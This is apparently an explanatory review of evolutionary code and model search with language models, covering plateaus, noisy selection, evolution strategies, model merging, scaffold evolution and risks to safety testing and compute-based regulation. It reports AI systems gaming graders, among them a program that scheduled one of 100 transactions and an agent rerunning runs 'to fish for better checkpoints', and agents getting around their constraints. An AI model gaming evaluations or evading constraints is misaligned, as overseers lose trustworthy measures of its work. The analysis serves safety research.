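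### How a typical run goes flat

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* examines 121 runs of 100 iterations each, covering four evolutionary systems, five language models and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. It calls the dominant pattern "jackpot-then-flat". The best program typically appeared three-quarters of the way through a run in mathematics and halfway through in programming. It was usually only four to six generations from the starting program. Most of the remaining work went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result.

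The runs also repeated themselves. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The growth may be partly automatic, because a longer run has more deleted lines for a new line to match. But the short gap between deletion and return suggests the models really were going back and forth.

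The most common edits adjusted numbers in the program, though edits that changed its structure or brought in an outside library were more likely to raise the score. The researchers also took programs from partway through the runs and adjusted their numbers with a standard tuning method, using 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the final result of the full run, so the later iterations had achieved little that this brief tuning could not.

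The runs plateaued even though their mutations were informed, which is evidence that blind mutation alone doesn't explain the stall. This fits the view that fixed objectives block discovery, since a search that rewards any rise in score will collect small, safe improvements. However, the study did not include a search without a fixed score for comparison.

Running searches for longer did not reliably improve results. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each, for 200 iterations, on five tasks. On the three tasks that involved computer systems, every method reached its best score after between 40 and 171 iterations. Starting new runs was often a better use of model calls than continuing old ones.

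The figure of 40 iterations comes from a method that exploited a flaw in its evaluator. The task was to schedule 100 transactions as efficiently as possible, but the evaluator never checked that the schedule included all of them. The winning program scheduled only one and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result.

Some designers now plan for plateaus. *ExpEvolve* (2026) describes a search that changes which kinds of edit it tries if its best score has stayed the same for the last few generations. The search returns to its normal behaviour once the score improves.

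### Evolution against repeated sampling

If evolution builds on its earlier discoveries, it should do better than asking the same model for a fresh answer many times and keeping the best one. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending up to $20 per method on each problem. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods. One generated every program from scratch. The other generated programs in batches and showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores.

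The batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and generating from scratch did so on four. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so luck may explain some of these results. But both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest tasks, where each method could write 50 programs.

Reformulating the problem helped more than changing the search method. For one problem, the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and his co-authors rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. The researchers call the open-endedness of current systems "confined" because people still choose how to formulate the problem. The larger improvement supports Taylor's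 argument that a search needs a rich enough space of possibilities, and so favours the view that a necessary condition is missing.

Evolving the scaffold around a model has produced mixed results. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They gave each method five attempts or rounds and averaged the results over three models.

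| Method | Solved without access to the tests | Solved with access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original scaffold, best of five attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Evolved scaffold, one attempt | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Evolved scaffold, best of five attempts | – | 79.0% |

Five rounds is a short evolutionary run, but it gained less than simply trying again. But on the ARC-AGI-3 games, evolving the scaffold for each game did 80% better than repeatedly refining the agent's attempts with a fixed scaffold, at the same cost. On another set of games, EdgeBench, it did 11% better. The researchers point out that these games leave plenty of room for improvement, have unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback. Detailed feedback can reward partial progress, much as the EQU experiment rewarded simpler logic functions.

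A larger budget is not always necessary either. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a search in which a model tests explicit hypotheses one after another. The search reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 model calls, whereas FunSearch generated 2 million programs for a single problem. The comparison is loose because the models are years apart, but it is some evidence against the idea that these searches stall mainly because they are too small.

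### When scores cannot tell better from worse

A search can also stall because it fails to detect its own improvements. *The Resolution Hypothesis* proposes that this is the main bottleneck when researchers evolve an AI agent's prompts, written skills, memories or scaffold without changing the model. Its experiments covered seven evolution methods and six models, with 1,030 independent runs and more than 10 million model calls.

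The problem is that an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose candidate A truly solves 50% of tasks and candidate B solves 52%, and we test each on 100 tasks. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{100} + \frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{100}} \approx 0.071,$$

or about 7 percentage points. The true difference is only 2 points, so luck can easily outweigh it. If we settle ties with a coin toss, B wins only about 61% of the time. To pick B 95% of the time, we would have to test each candidate on about 3,400 tasks.

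In practice, searches often have much less evidence than this. The researchers generated 100 written skills for an agent and tried each one 16 times on ten new Terminal-Bench tasks. Some skills helped, and picking the best one for each task raised the success rate by about 3.3 percentage points more than chance would have if all the skills had been equally good.

But the usual selection methods could not find the good skills. In a second pool of 100 skills, comparing two skills by one attempt each picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Using two attempts each did not help. Language models that read the full record of an attempt picked the better skill between 45.4% and 49% of the time.

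Over many rounds, these errors created the appearance of progress because the searches kept the luckiest candidates. Two of the methods recorded gains of 6.9 to 9 percentage points during their runs. When the researchers retested the same candidates with eight attempts per task instead of one, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

Some published gains are far too large to be luck, but most of those came from faults in the graders. The researchers looked for the instruction most responsible for each gain and added it alone to the original agent. That one sentence typically produced 90% of the gain. Often it just told the agent to write its answers in the one format that the grader accepted. Once the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8.

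The two-candidate example shows why such shortcuts survive. If B solved 70% of tasks instead of 52%, it would beat A in more than 99% of tests. Noisy selection therefore keeps shortcuts that raise the score this much, even though it loses small, real improvements.

These results count against weak mutation as the cause of the stall, because the models did propose useful changes. They fit best with the view that a condition is missing, in this case selection that separates better candidates from worse ones. The size of the search matters too, but these searches need more tests per candidate, not larger populations. The results also bear on the view that the stall depends on how we measure it, since they show that a poor measure can produce false signs of progress as well as hide real progress.

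The evidence on selection comes only from Terminal-Bench and doesn't cover systems like AlphaEvolve when their evaluators give a program the same score every time. The researchers note that searches with such evaluators have made steady gains in speeding up code for graphics chips, solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and playing Atari games. Noisy scores can't explain why runs on exactly scored mathematical problems stopped improving. The limits that people set on the search space are a better explanation.

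### Variety in code and variety in behaviour

Training may make language models less varied than a long search needs. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning can favour "safe, homogeneous outputs" because it rewards the average success of a single attempt. Suppose one approach solves 60% of problems and another solves the remaining 40%. With one attempt per problem, a model does best by always using the first approach. With two attempts, it could solve every problem by trying both, but its training did not reward it for keeping the second. An evolutionary search makes hundreds or thousands of attempts, so this loss of variety could hurt it a lot, though how much it does in practice is unclear.

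*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) shows that code can stay varied while behaviour converges. The researchers had a language model write programs for Core War, a game in which each program tries to make its opponents crash. In every round, a MAP-Elites search evolved a new program to beat the winners of earlier rounds. They repeated the whole process 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written program.

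Each new program's behaviour was measured by its results against 317 human-written opponents that it had not trained against. Over the rounds, the programs beat or tied with more of these opponents. Their behaviour also became more similar across runs and changed more slowly within each run, but their code stayed as varied as before.

The convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics over many runs. The slowdown within runs was partly a result of the setup, because each new opponent matters less as the list of past winners grows. That effect cannot explain why separate runs became more alike. The more likely reason is that Core War rewards one general way of fighting. The model does not seem to have simply written the same program repeatedly, since the code did not converge.

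This result favours the missing-condition view, because evolution can produce little that is new in a world with few good ways to win. It also weakens the case against fixed objectives, since behaviour began to settle even though the objective changed every round.

Evolution did achieve much more than a few samples in this game. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the specialists defeated 89.1% of the programs, compared with 22.1% for the best of eight fresh samples. However, each specialist took 1,000 iterations to evolve, so evolution used far more computation.

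### Improvement over several rounds

An agent that improves once may not improve again. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) optimised an agent on hard Terminal-Bench tasks, added new tasks, and optimised it again on the whole set.

| Method | First tasks, after round 1 | All tasks, before round 2 | All tasks, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
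| GEPA, which evolves the prompt | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness, which edits the scaffold's code | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL, which rejects changes that break something | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round. Much of the new text was about particular tasks, which may be why the prompt did not help with new tasks. The researchers conclude that gains compound only if the search rejects changes that damage existing abilities. This is plausible, but RELAI-VCL is their own company's method, and the agents attempted each task only twice, so several of the differences could be due to luck.

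In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey published in September, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing studies show systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The studies do not show that self-improvement can continue without limit or reliably speed up. Wu, Xu and colleagues also warn that repeated optimisation alone does not count as recursive improvement, which requires the system to become better at improving.

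The longest runs that kept improving are encouraging but still short by evolutionary standards. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its best scores over 80 rounds. In *CodeEvolve*, a small open-weight model first scored below AlphaEvolve's best result on a circle-packing problem, but passed it after 50 more rounds (2.93957 against 2.93794). This supports the view that some runs are too short, though the margin is less than 0.1%.

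TTT-Discover, which trains the language model during the search, produced a larger gain. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, TTT-Discover improved by more than 15% on the best human versions of a graphics-chip program used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure system. Because the model changed during the search, this result does not show what evolution can do with a fixed model.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a related test of research agents. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training language models, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did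 not improve performance at all.

This test used research agents without a population or a rule for choosing parents, so it can't show that evolutionary search stalls. But the agents exploited noisy scores in much the same way as the searches in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still did not match it, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem.

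### What a decisive test would look like

A decisive test would use one fixed language model, so that no late improvement could come from a better model. It would give evolution and repeated sampling the same amount of compute, including the compute used to test candidates, and would run each method many times. *The Resolution Hypothesis* estimates that detecting a difference of 3.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a typical margin in published comparisons, takes about 23 runs of each method.

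The runs should last perhaps 10,000 iterations instead of 100 or 200. In the experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, one dollar paid for 25 to 40 generations of ShinkaEvolve. At that price, 23 runs of each method would cost roughly $12,000 to $18,000 in model calls, which many research groups could afford.

At regular intervals, an evaluator hidden from the search would score the best candidates on new tasks, and people would check the winners for shortcuts. The problem must also leave room for improvement. Circle packing is unsuitable because every search must level off as it approaches the best possible arrangement. A growing set of tasks would work better, provided both methods receive the same tasks.

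If evolution's held-out scores kept rising after repeated sampling's had levelled off, evolution would be building on its discoveries. If both levelled off at the same score, the limit would probably be the model or the search space, and researchers could change one at a time to find out which. If the scores used for selection rose while evolution's held-out scores stayed flat, the problem would be in selection.

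## Could evolutionary search produce dangerous capabilities?

A search that eventually stalls can still find something harmful first. Whether evolutionary search is a plausible route to dangerous capabilities therefore depends on what it can reach before it levels off. The most ambitious argument for worrying about it starts from natural evolution and has four steps:

1. An undirected process produced human intelligence once.
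2. People can build an algorithm that does the same with far less computation.
3. Superhuman AI requires open-endedness, so developers who want it will have to build open-ended systems.
4. A process that produces general intelligence will also produce dangerous abilities.

### Repeating what nature did

Nobody disputes step 1, but it is weak evidence about how hard the process is to repeat, since every civilisation would find that evolution had produced it, however hard that was. Repeating the process directly is also out of reach, because simulating the nervous systems alone would take an estimated $10^{41}$ operations.

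Clune proposes a shortcut, the AI-generating algorithm. It would automate three things that researchers mostly do by hand:

- The design of the neural network. When Clune wrote in 2019, an automated search had already found a network that beat every human-designed one on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.
- The rules by which the network learns. An outer search looks for networks that learn quickly, much as evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime.
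- The environments in which it learns. POET, with its evolving obstacle courses, was an early attempt.

Clune considers the environments the least understood part and probably the hardest. An algorithm can't just favour environments that make agents more intelligent, because an intelligence test gives no guidance until the agents are already fairly intelligent. Breeding bacteria for their IQ test scores, for example, wouldn't make them more intelligent. One fixed world isn't enough either, because an agent that only played virtual football would never learn to drive or write poetry.

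Clune gave several reasons why AI-generating algorithms might be the fastest route to general AI. In fields such as computer vision, learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. An AI-generating algorithm could also immediately use any increase in computing power. And small teams can start work on one now, whereas combining dozens of hand-made parts might take an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. Clune thought his route was more likely to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain, and he expected hand-built systems to perform better in the near to middle term.

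Today's strongest models don't fit either route neatly. People still design much of the training, but human writing supplies the varied material that an evolving environment would otherwise have to generate. Nobody has produced general intelligence from scratch with an AI-generating algorithm, so step 2 remains a conjecture. Clune's plan doesn't depend on evolution, because other methods, including gradient-based ones, can run the outer search.

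### Whether superhuman AI needs open-endedness

Step 3 comes from Hughes and colleagues, who reason that a superhuman AI must be able to make discoveries. They argue that a fixed collection of text and images can't easily teach this skill, because people seldom record in full how ideas and inventions develop. An AI would have to propose ideas, test them and learn from the results, as scientists do. A sufficient dataset could exist in principle, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. In 2024 they expected progress from scaling up training on existing data alone to plateau soon.

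That forecast is hard to check because developers supplemented existing data with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. Hughes and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as one of four overlapping paths to open-endedness, along with self-improvement, automatic task generation, and evolutionary algorithms. Superhuman AI could therefore need open-endedness without needing evolution. AlphaGo, one of their examples of an open-ended system, used reinforcement learning and played against itself.

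Step 4 is plausible. Parasites soon evolved in Tierra because exploiting other creatures helped them reproduce, even though nobody rewarded exploitation. But a system doesn't need general intelligence to cause severe harm. One ability, such as finding flaws in widely used software, could be enough. A search that starts from a trained model and has a definite target is much closer to producing such an ability than undirected evolution is to producing a mind. It can change the model's weights, its scaffold, or the artefacts it produces, such as programs and designs.

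### Evolving the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour. Developers normally train them with gradients: they calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the score, then adjust all the weights accordingly. Evolution strategies, a family of methods that dates from the 1960s, avoid this calculation. The computer makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies, and moves the original in the directions that helped. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, use an update that amounts to

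$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\left(F_1\epsilon_1 + F_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + F_n\epsilon_n\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the current set of weights, $n$ is the number of copies, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise for copy $i$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. $F_i$ is the score of the copy with weights $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

Take a model with only two weights, 1 and 2, and let $\sigma$ be 0.1. One copy raises the first weight by 0.1 and another lowers it by 0.1. Two more copies do the same with the second weight. The four copies score 6, 4, 5 and 5, so the sum is

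$$6\,(1,0) + 4\,(-1,0) + 5\,(0,1) + 5\,(0,-1) = (2,0).$$

Dividing by $n\sigma = 0.4$ gives $(5,0)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the first weight rises from 1 to 1.05 and the second stays at 2. In practice the noise changes every weight of every copy at once.

This method is easy to run on many machines at once. A random-number generator produces the same noise whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. If each machine has the others' seeds, it can recreate their noise, so the machines only have to exchange scores. For a model with 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each, a full set of changes would take up 14 gigabytes, but a score takes up only a few bytes. Using this approach with 1,440 parallel workers, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI took under ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk.

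Evolution strategies send little data between machines, which matters for safety because machines in different places could share a training run over slow connections. Each machine would still need enough memory to hold the whole model. But evolution strategies use much less memory than gradient training, so hardware that can run a model may be enough to retrain it.

### Results on billion-weight models

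*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution strategies to seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Researchers had long assumed that the method would not work on large language models. Earlier experiments used networks with a few million weights at most, and often 10,000 copies or more per step, while this paper used only 30. The models were trained on Countdown, a task in which they combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies beat two standard reinforcement-learning methods on all seven models.

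Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with one of those methods, GRPO, in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. GRPO samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. Two models appear in both studies. The table shows the percentage of Countdown problems solved.

| Model and method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
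|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, evolution strategies | 37.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, evolution strategies | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | 14.5 | 37.6 |

GRPO did far better in the second study, so a poor GRPO set-up probably explains much of evolution's advantage in the first. Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies damaged abilities that models already had. When they trained a model on Countdown this way, its accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, fell by about 10%, whereas it stayed stable with GRPO.

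*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this forgetting to overfitting on a small training set, and reports that earlier abilities largely survive under suitable settings. With equal computation, GRPO improved models more when they had one attempt per problem, but evolution strategies did better when they had 16 or 32. In the easier of two set-ups, GRPO left models worse than before training at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Success over many attempts is the more relevant measure if someone can check answers automatically, because one right answer in 32 is then enough.

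Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used much larger populations in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each table of weights by multiplying two thin strips of random numbers. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights would normally need almost 17 million random numbers per copy, but strips one number wide need only 8,192. For models with billions of weights, this made training about a hundred times as fast as with ordinary evolution strategies.

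In 12 hours on 32 GPUs, EGGROLL raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one. On HMMT, another contest, its score rose only from 11% to 13%. A small language model evolved from scratch, with more than a million copies per step, took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as a network of similar dimensions trained with gradients, and predicted text slightly better.

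### Why random noise works at all

According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), Qiu and colleagues think 30 random changes can improve a model with billions of weights partly because of low intrinsic dimension, meaning that relatively few directions in the space of possible weights matter for a task.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that large pretrained models also have many better versions nearby. In one experiment, they made 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the best and let them vote on each answer, without any gradual updates. With 50 copies voting, this approach mostly matched or beat standard training methods that used the same amount of computation, though part of the gain came from better-formatted answers. Larger models had a higher share of noisy copies that improved on the original. Each copy tended to get better at some tasks and worse at others.

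*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested the limits of this method with 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models. For 12 of the models, the search found copies that were better at school mathematics problems. But for the three behaviours that required the most precise changes to the weights, it found no better copies of any model. Random search can therefore bring out an ability that pretraining has made easy to reach, but it fails when the right changes are rare.

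### Selecting and merging whole models

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training, which combines selection with gradients. Several models train side by side with different settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. From time to time, weak models copy the weights of stronger ones and continue with slightly altered settings.

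Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied this to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. In one experiment, they trained eight copies of a 4-billion-weight model on logic puzzles for 66 hours each and compared the results with those of eight separate training runs that used the same resources.

| Starting settings | Models compared | Population-based training | Separate runs |
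|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | average of all eight | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| Well tuned | best in validation | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| Poor | average of all eight | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Poor | best in validation | 76.7% | 45.9% |

Selection hardly improved the best model when the researchers had already tuned the settings, but it prevented a collapse when they chose poor ones. The average gain was larger on three other benchmarks, but in this experiment population-based training mainly replaced skill at tuning. That could matter for safety, because a lack of this skill may be part of what keeps some groups from training dangerous models.

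*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) evolves a population of four "teacher" versions of a 7-billion-weight coding model, which write programming problems, and four "student" versions, which try to solve them. A computer runs the students' code to check their answers. Teachers get a higher reward when students fail more often, but none if every attempt fails. A single model that set its own problems soon settled on ones it could reliably solve, while the population's problems kept getting more complex and varied. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the population's members averaged 27.0%, compared with 17.3% for the single model. Each member had as much computation as the single model, so the population as a whole used several times more.

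Model merging needs no gradient training. It combines the weights of existing models, for example by averaging them layer by layer, and an evolutionary algorithm searches for the best proportions. With three models of 32 layers each, this means choosing 96 numbers instead of billions. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes a search of 1,000 trials that merged a Japanese language model with two mathematics models, all with 7 billion weights. The resulting model could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) uses evolution to choose where to divide the models as well as the proportions, with selection that favours variety.

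*Darwin Family* (2026) presents eight merged models with 4 to 35 billion weights, and puts the computation needed to make them at between a thousandth and a millionth of what pretraining takes. The paper's main example beat one of its parent models by 1.4 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. That is a difference of about three questions, which could easily be due to chance. Merging still complicates safety testing, because developers may have tested each parent for dangerous capabilities but not the merged model.

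### Changing the scaffold after release

Developers usually test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, using whatever scaffold the testers have. Users can then evolve a better scaffold without changing the model's weights. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved a scaffold that more than tripled the SWE-bench score of a model that the search had not used. A test of that model with the original scaffold would have badly underestimated what it could do.

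The gap can be smaller. The Darwin Gödel Machine started from a very simple scaffold, and in later experiments evolving the scaffold helped much more on the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games than on Terminal-Bench. Tests before release are therefore most likely to underestimate a model on tasks that nobody has built good tools for yet. These may well include dangerous tasks, since few testers have had reason to build tools for them.

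A test before release measures a model with one scaffold, so it can miss capabilities that a better scaffold would bring out. Testers can reduce this risk by searching for better scaffolds themselves, and by strengthening safeguards well before measured capabilities reach a dangerous level. They can also repeat the tests as scaffolds improve. But a developer that has published the weights cannot take them back if a later test finds a dangerous capability.

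### Hazardous artefacts

A search can also produce something dangerous without making any AI system more capable. It might find a program that exploits a software flaw, a mathematical method that breaks a widely used cipher, or a design for a harmful substance. Hughes and colleagues list these dual-use results among the risks of open-ended systems, and think the danger is greater if a system can act on its environment immediately.

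Tests of the model alone can miss this danger. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would fail almost any test, because testers seldom make that many attempts. An evolutionary search may routinely make that many (FunSearch generated millions of programs), and it keeps the successes. Once the search has found a solution, people can copy and use it without the model that produced it.

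### What makes an ability searchable

Whether a search of this kind succeeds depends largely on its evaluator. Suppose each candidate costs $g$ to generate and $e$ to test, and works with probability $p$. The expected cost of one success is

$$\frac{g+e}{p}.$$

If one candidate in 10,000 works and each costs 5 cents to generate, finding one that works costs $600 on average when each test costs 1 cent, and about $5 million when each test costs $500.

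The evaluator must also be reliable. If one candidate in 10,000 succeeds and the evaluator wrongly accepts 1% of failures, it will accept about 100 false successes for each real one. Evolution can do better than blind sampling by building on partial successes, but only if the evaluator rewards them, as Avida's did with the simpler logic functions that led to EQU. Wu and colleagues' survey of recursive self-improvement identifies feedback quality as one of the field's central constraints.

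Four areas of concern differ greatly in this respect.

| Area | Cheapest automatic test | Typical cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Run the program and see whether the attack works | Very low | High |
| AI research | Train or run a model and score it | Low for small models, very high for large ones | Moderate |
| Biology | Predict the result with a computer | Low | Often poor for anything new |
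| Persuasion | Try a message on simulated people, or count clicks | Low | Poor as a measure of changed beliefs |

Software flaws are the easiest to search for, because a computer can test an attack in a closed environment within seconds, usually with a clear result. Sakana AI describes its Core War experiment as a foundation for cybersecurity systems whose agents find, exploit and patch flaws. The same kind of testing helps defenders, who can check their repairs just as quickly. Attacks on real networks are harder to search for, because those networks vary and a failed attempt may alert somebody.

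In AI research, experiments on small models are cheap and run automatically, but an improvement may disappear in a larger model, and testing it there can cost millions of dollars. Noisy scores and flawed graders also mislead these searches, as they did in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. Still, AI developers already have benchmarks, computers and a strong commercial reason to improve their evaluators.

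In biology, a reliable test usually requires a laboratory experiment, which takes time, materials and skilled people, so a fully automated search is much harder than in software. Better predictive models or automated laboratories would make it easier, which could be dangerous, but they would also speed up medical research. A tool accurate enough to screen out harmful designs could also guide a search for them, so its owners need to control who can use it.

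There is no good test of persuasion, because changes in belief take time to appear and have many causes. A search that used simulated people would probably end up exploiting quirks of the simulation. A large online platform can measure clicks from millions of real people, so a search could easily optimize for attention, but a message that gets clicks doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind.

### The case against evolution as a route

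Gradient training and reinforcement learning produced today's strongest models, and evolutionary search has produced nothing comparable from scratch. OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 came mostly from single prompts and did not depend on evolving a population, even though mathematics should suit evolutionary search because a computer can check many of the answers.

Evolution strategies may not differ much from gradient-based training. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their update converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows and the noise shrinks. The random changes, weighted by their scores, average out to the direction in which the score rises fastest. The method also optimises one fixed score, so it is a directed search and lacks the undirected invention that the argument from nature relies on.

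On this view, people who worry about dangerous capabilities should watch how developers train large models, and treat evolutionary methods as a technical detail.

### Evolution on top of trained models

This objection is strong against evolving intelligence from scratch but much weaker against evolution that starts from a trained model, because gradient training and evolution then work together. In AlphaEvolve, a stronger language model wrote better mutations, so progress in ordinary training also improved the evolutionary search. Xu and colleagues applied selection to models that were learning by gradients. Ba and colleagues trained models with GRPO and evolution strategies in turn, to combine GRPO's better results on single attempts with evolution's better results over many attempts.

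Gan and Isola conclude that the choice between gradients, evolution and brute-force selection matters little after strong pretraining. If they are right, evolution can increase risk without outperforming reinforcement learning, because it is available to people who can't use reinforcement learning. Someone might have enough memory to run a model but not to train it with gradients. Someone else might have access to a model only through a company's interface, where they can't change its weights but can still evolve its prompts and scaffold.

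Several laboratories are pursuing this combination. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, researchers at Apple worked on population-based training, and Cognizant's AI laboratory worked on evolution strategies. Sakana AI has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, which it plans to achieve through evolutionary search and automated research. In 2024, one of its projects used a language model in an evolutionary loop to write a new method for training language models. Its ALE-Agent system came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants.

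Sakana AI wants self-improvement to work on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets". If it succeeds, more organisations will be able to produce advanced capabilities, including dangerous ones. But the company reports that some of its systems' self-modifications passed benchmarks and then failed in use, and that agents found ways around their constraints. The lack of reliable evaluators limits its systems too.

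On this evidence, undirected evolution is still unlikely to produce a new mind. But a search that starts from a strong model and has a reliable evaluator that needs little compute could plausibly produce a dangerous capability now, most likely one involving software flaws.

### What compute thresholds catch and miss

Some AI laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning.

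Such thresholds would probably cover an attempt to evolve a powerful model from scratch. In EGGROLL's small experiment, evolution needed 180 times as much compute as gradient training. If that ratio is any guide, an evolved model would cross the threshold at a much lower level of ability than a gradient-trained one. The thresholds also cover many of the strong models that a more plausible search would start from.

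They are much worse at catching what people add afterwards. Suppose each of the 32 GPUs in the 14-billion-weight EGGROLL experiment performed $10^{15}$ operations per second for the full 12 hours, or 43,200 seconds. The total would be

$$32 \times 43{,}200 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations,}$$

which is about 7,000 times below the EU threshold. Merging can use even less, and regulators would have to decide whether to add up the computation that went into all the parents. A search for better scaffolds or artefacts need not train any model, so it can run for months without adding to the count.

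Lowering the thresholds would not solve this. A limit near $10^{21}$ operations would cover many harmless projects and still miss searches that do no training. For those searches, what the evaluator rewards is a better warning sign than the amount of computation. A short search that rewards working attacks on widely used software needs special scrutiny that a long search for better ways to pack circles does not.

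## The argument that open-ended search is harder to control

People can usually predict roughly what a directed search will produce from what its evaluator rewards, which makes those rewards a useful warning sign. Open-ended search has no fixed final goal, so its rewards are a less reliable guide to what it will produce. Some researchers argue that this makes open-ended search harder to control than ordinary training.

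### Three levels of incentive

In their 2020 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues separate three things that can come apart in an open-ended search:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants, which normally includes not causing harm.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are the drives of the agents that the search produces, if those agents can learn.

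Their main example is human evolution, which they treat as if someone had started it to create beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to beneficial intelligence. Humans evolved anyway, with drives such as hunger and sexual desire that had helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. These drives no longer match the incentive that produced them. In rich countries, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation, and birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children.

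In directed search, the algorithm usually rewards the ideal objective or something very close to it. Someone training an image classifier can reward accuracy, and if the classifier confuses wolves with dogs, they can add more pictures of both. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is a guess about which conditions will lead to good inventions. A designer who dislikes the results may have to change the conditions and wait to see what evolves. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this role to regulating an economy rather than designing a product.

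Tierra shows how indirect this kind of steering is. When Ray made processor time proportional to a program's length, programs grew to several hundred instructions and two communities died out. Neither result would have been easy to predict from the new rule.

The outcome may still be predictable in broad terms. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random numbers. If the copies end up alike, a designer can predict the general result even without predicting the details. In the Core War experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the programs' behaviour became more similar across separate runs, which is mildly encouraging.

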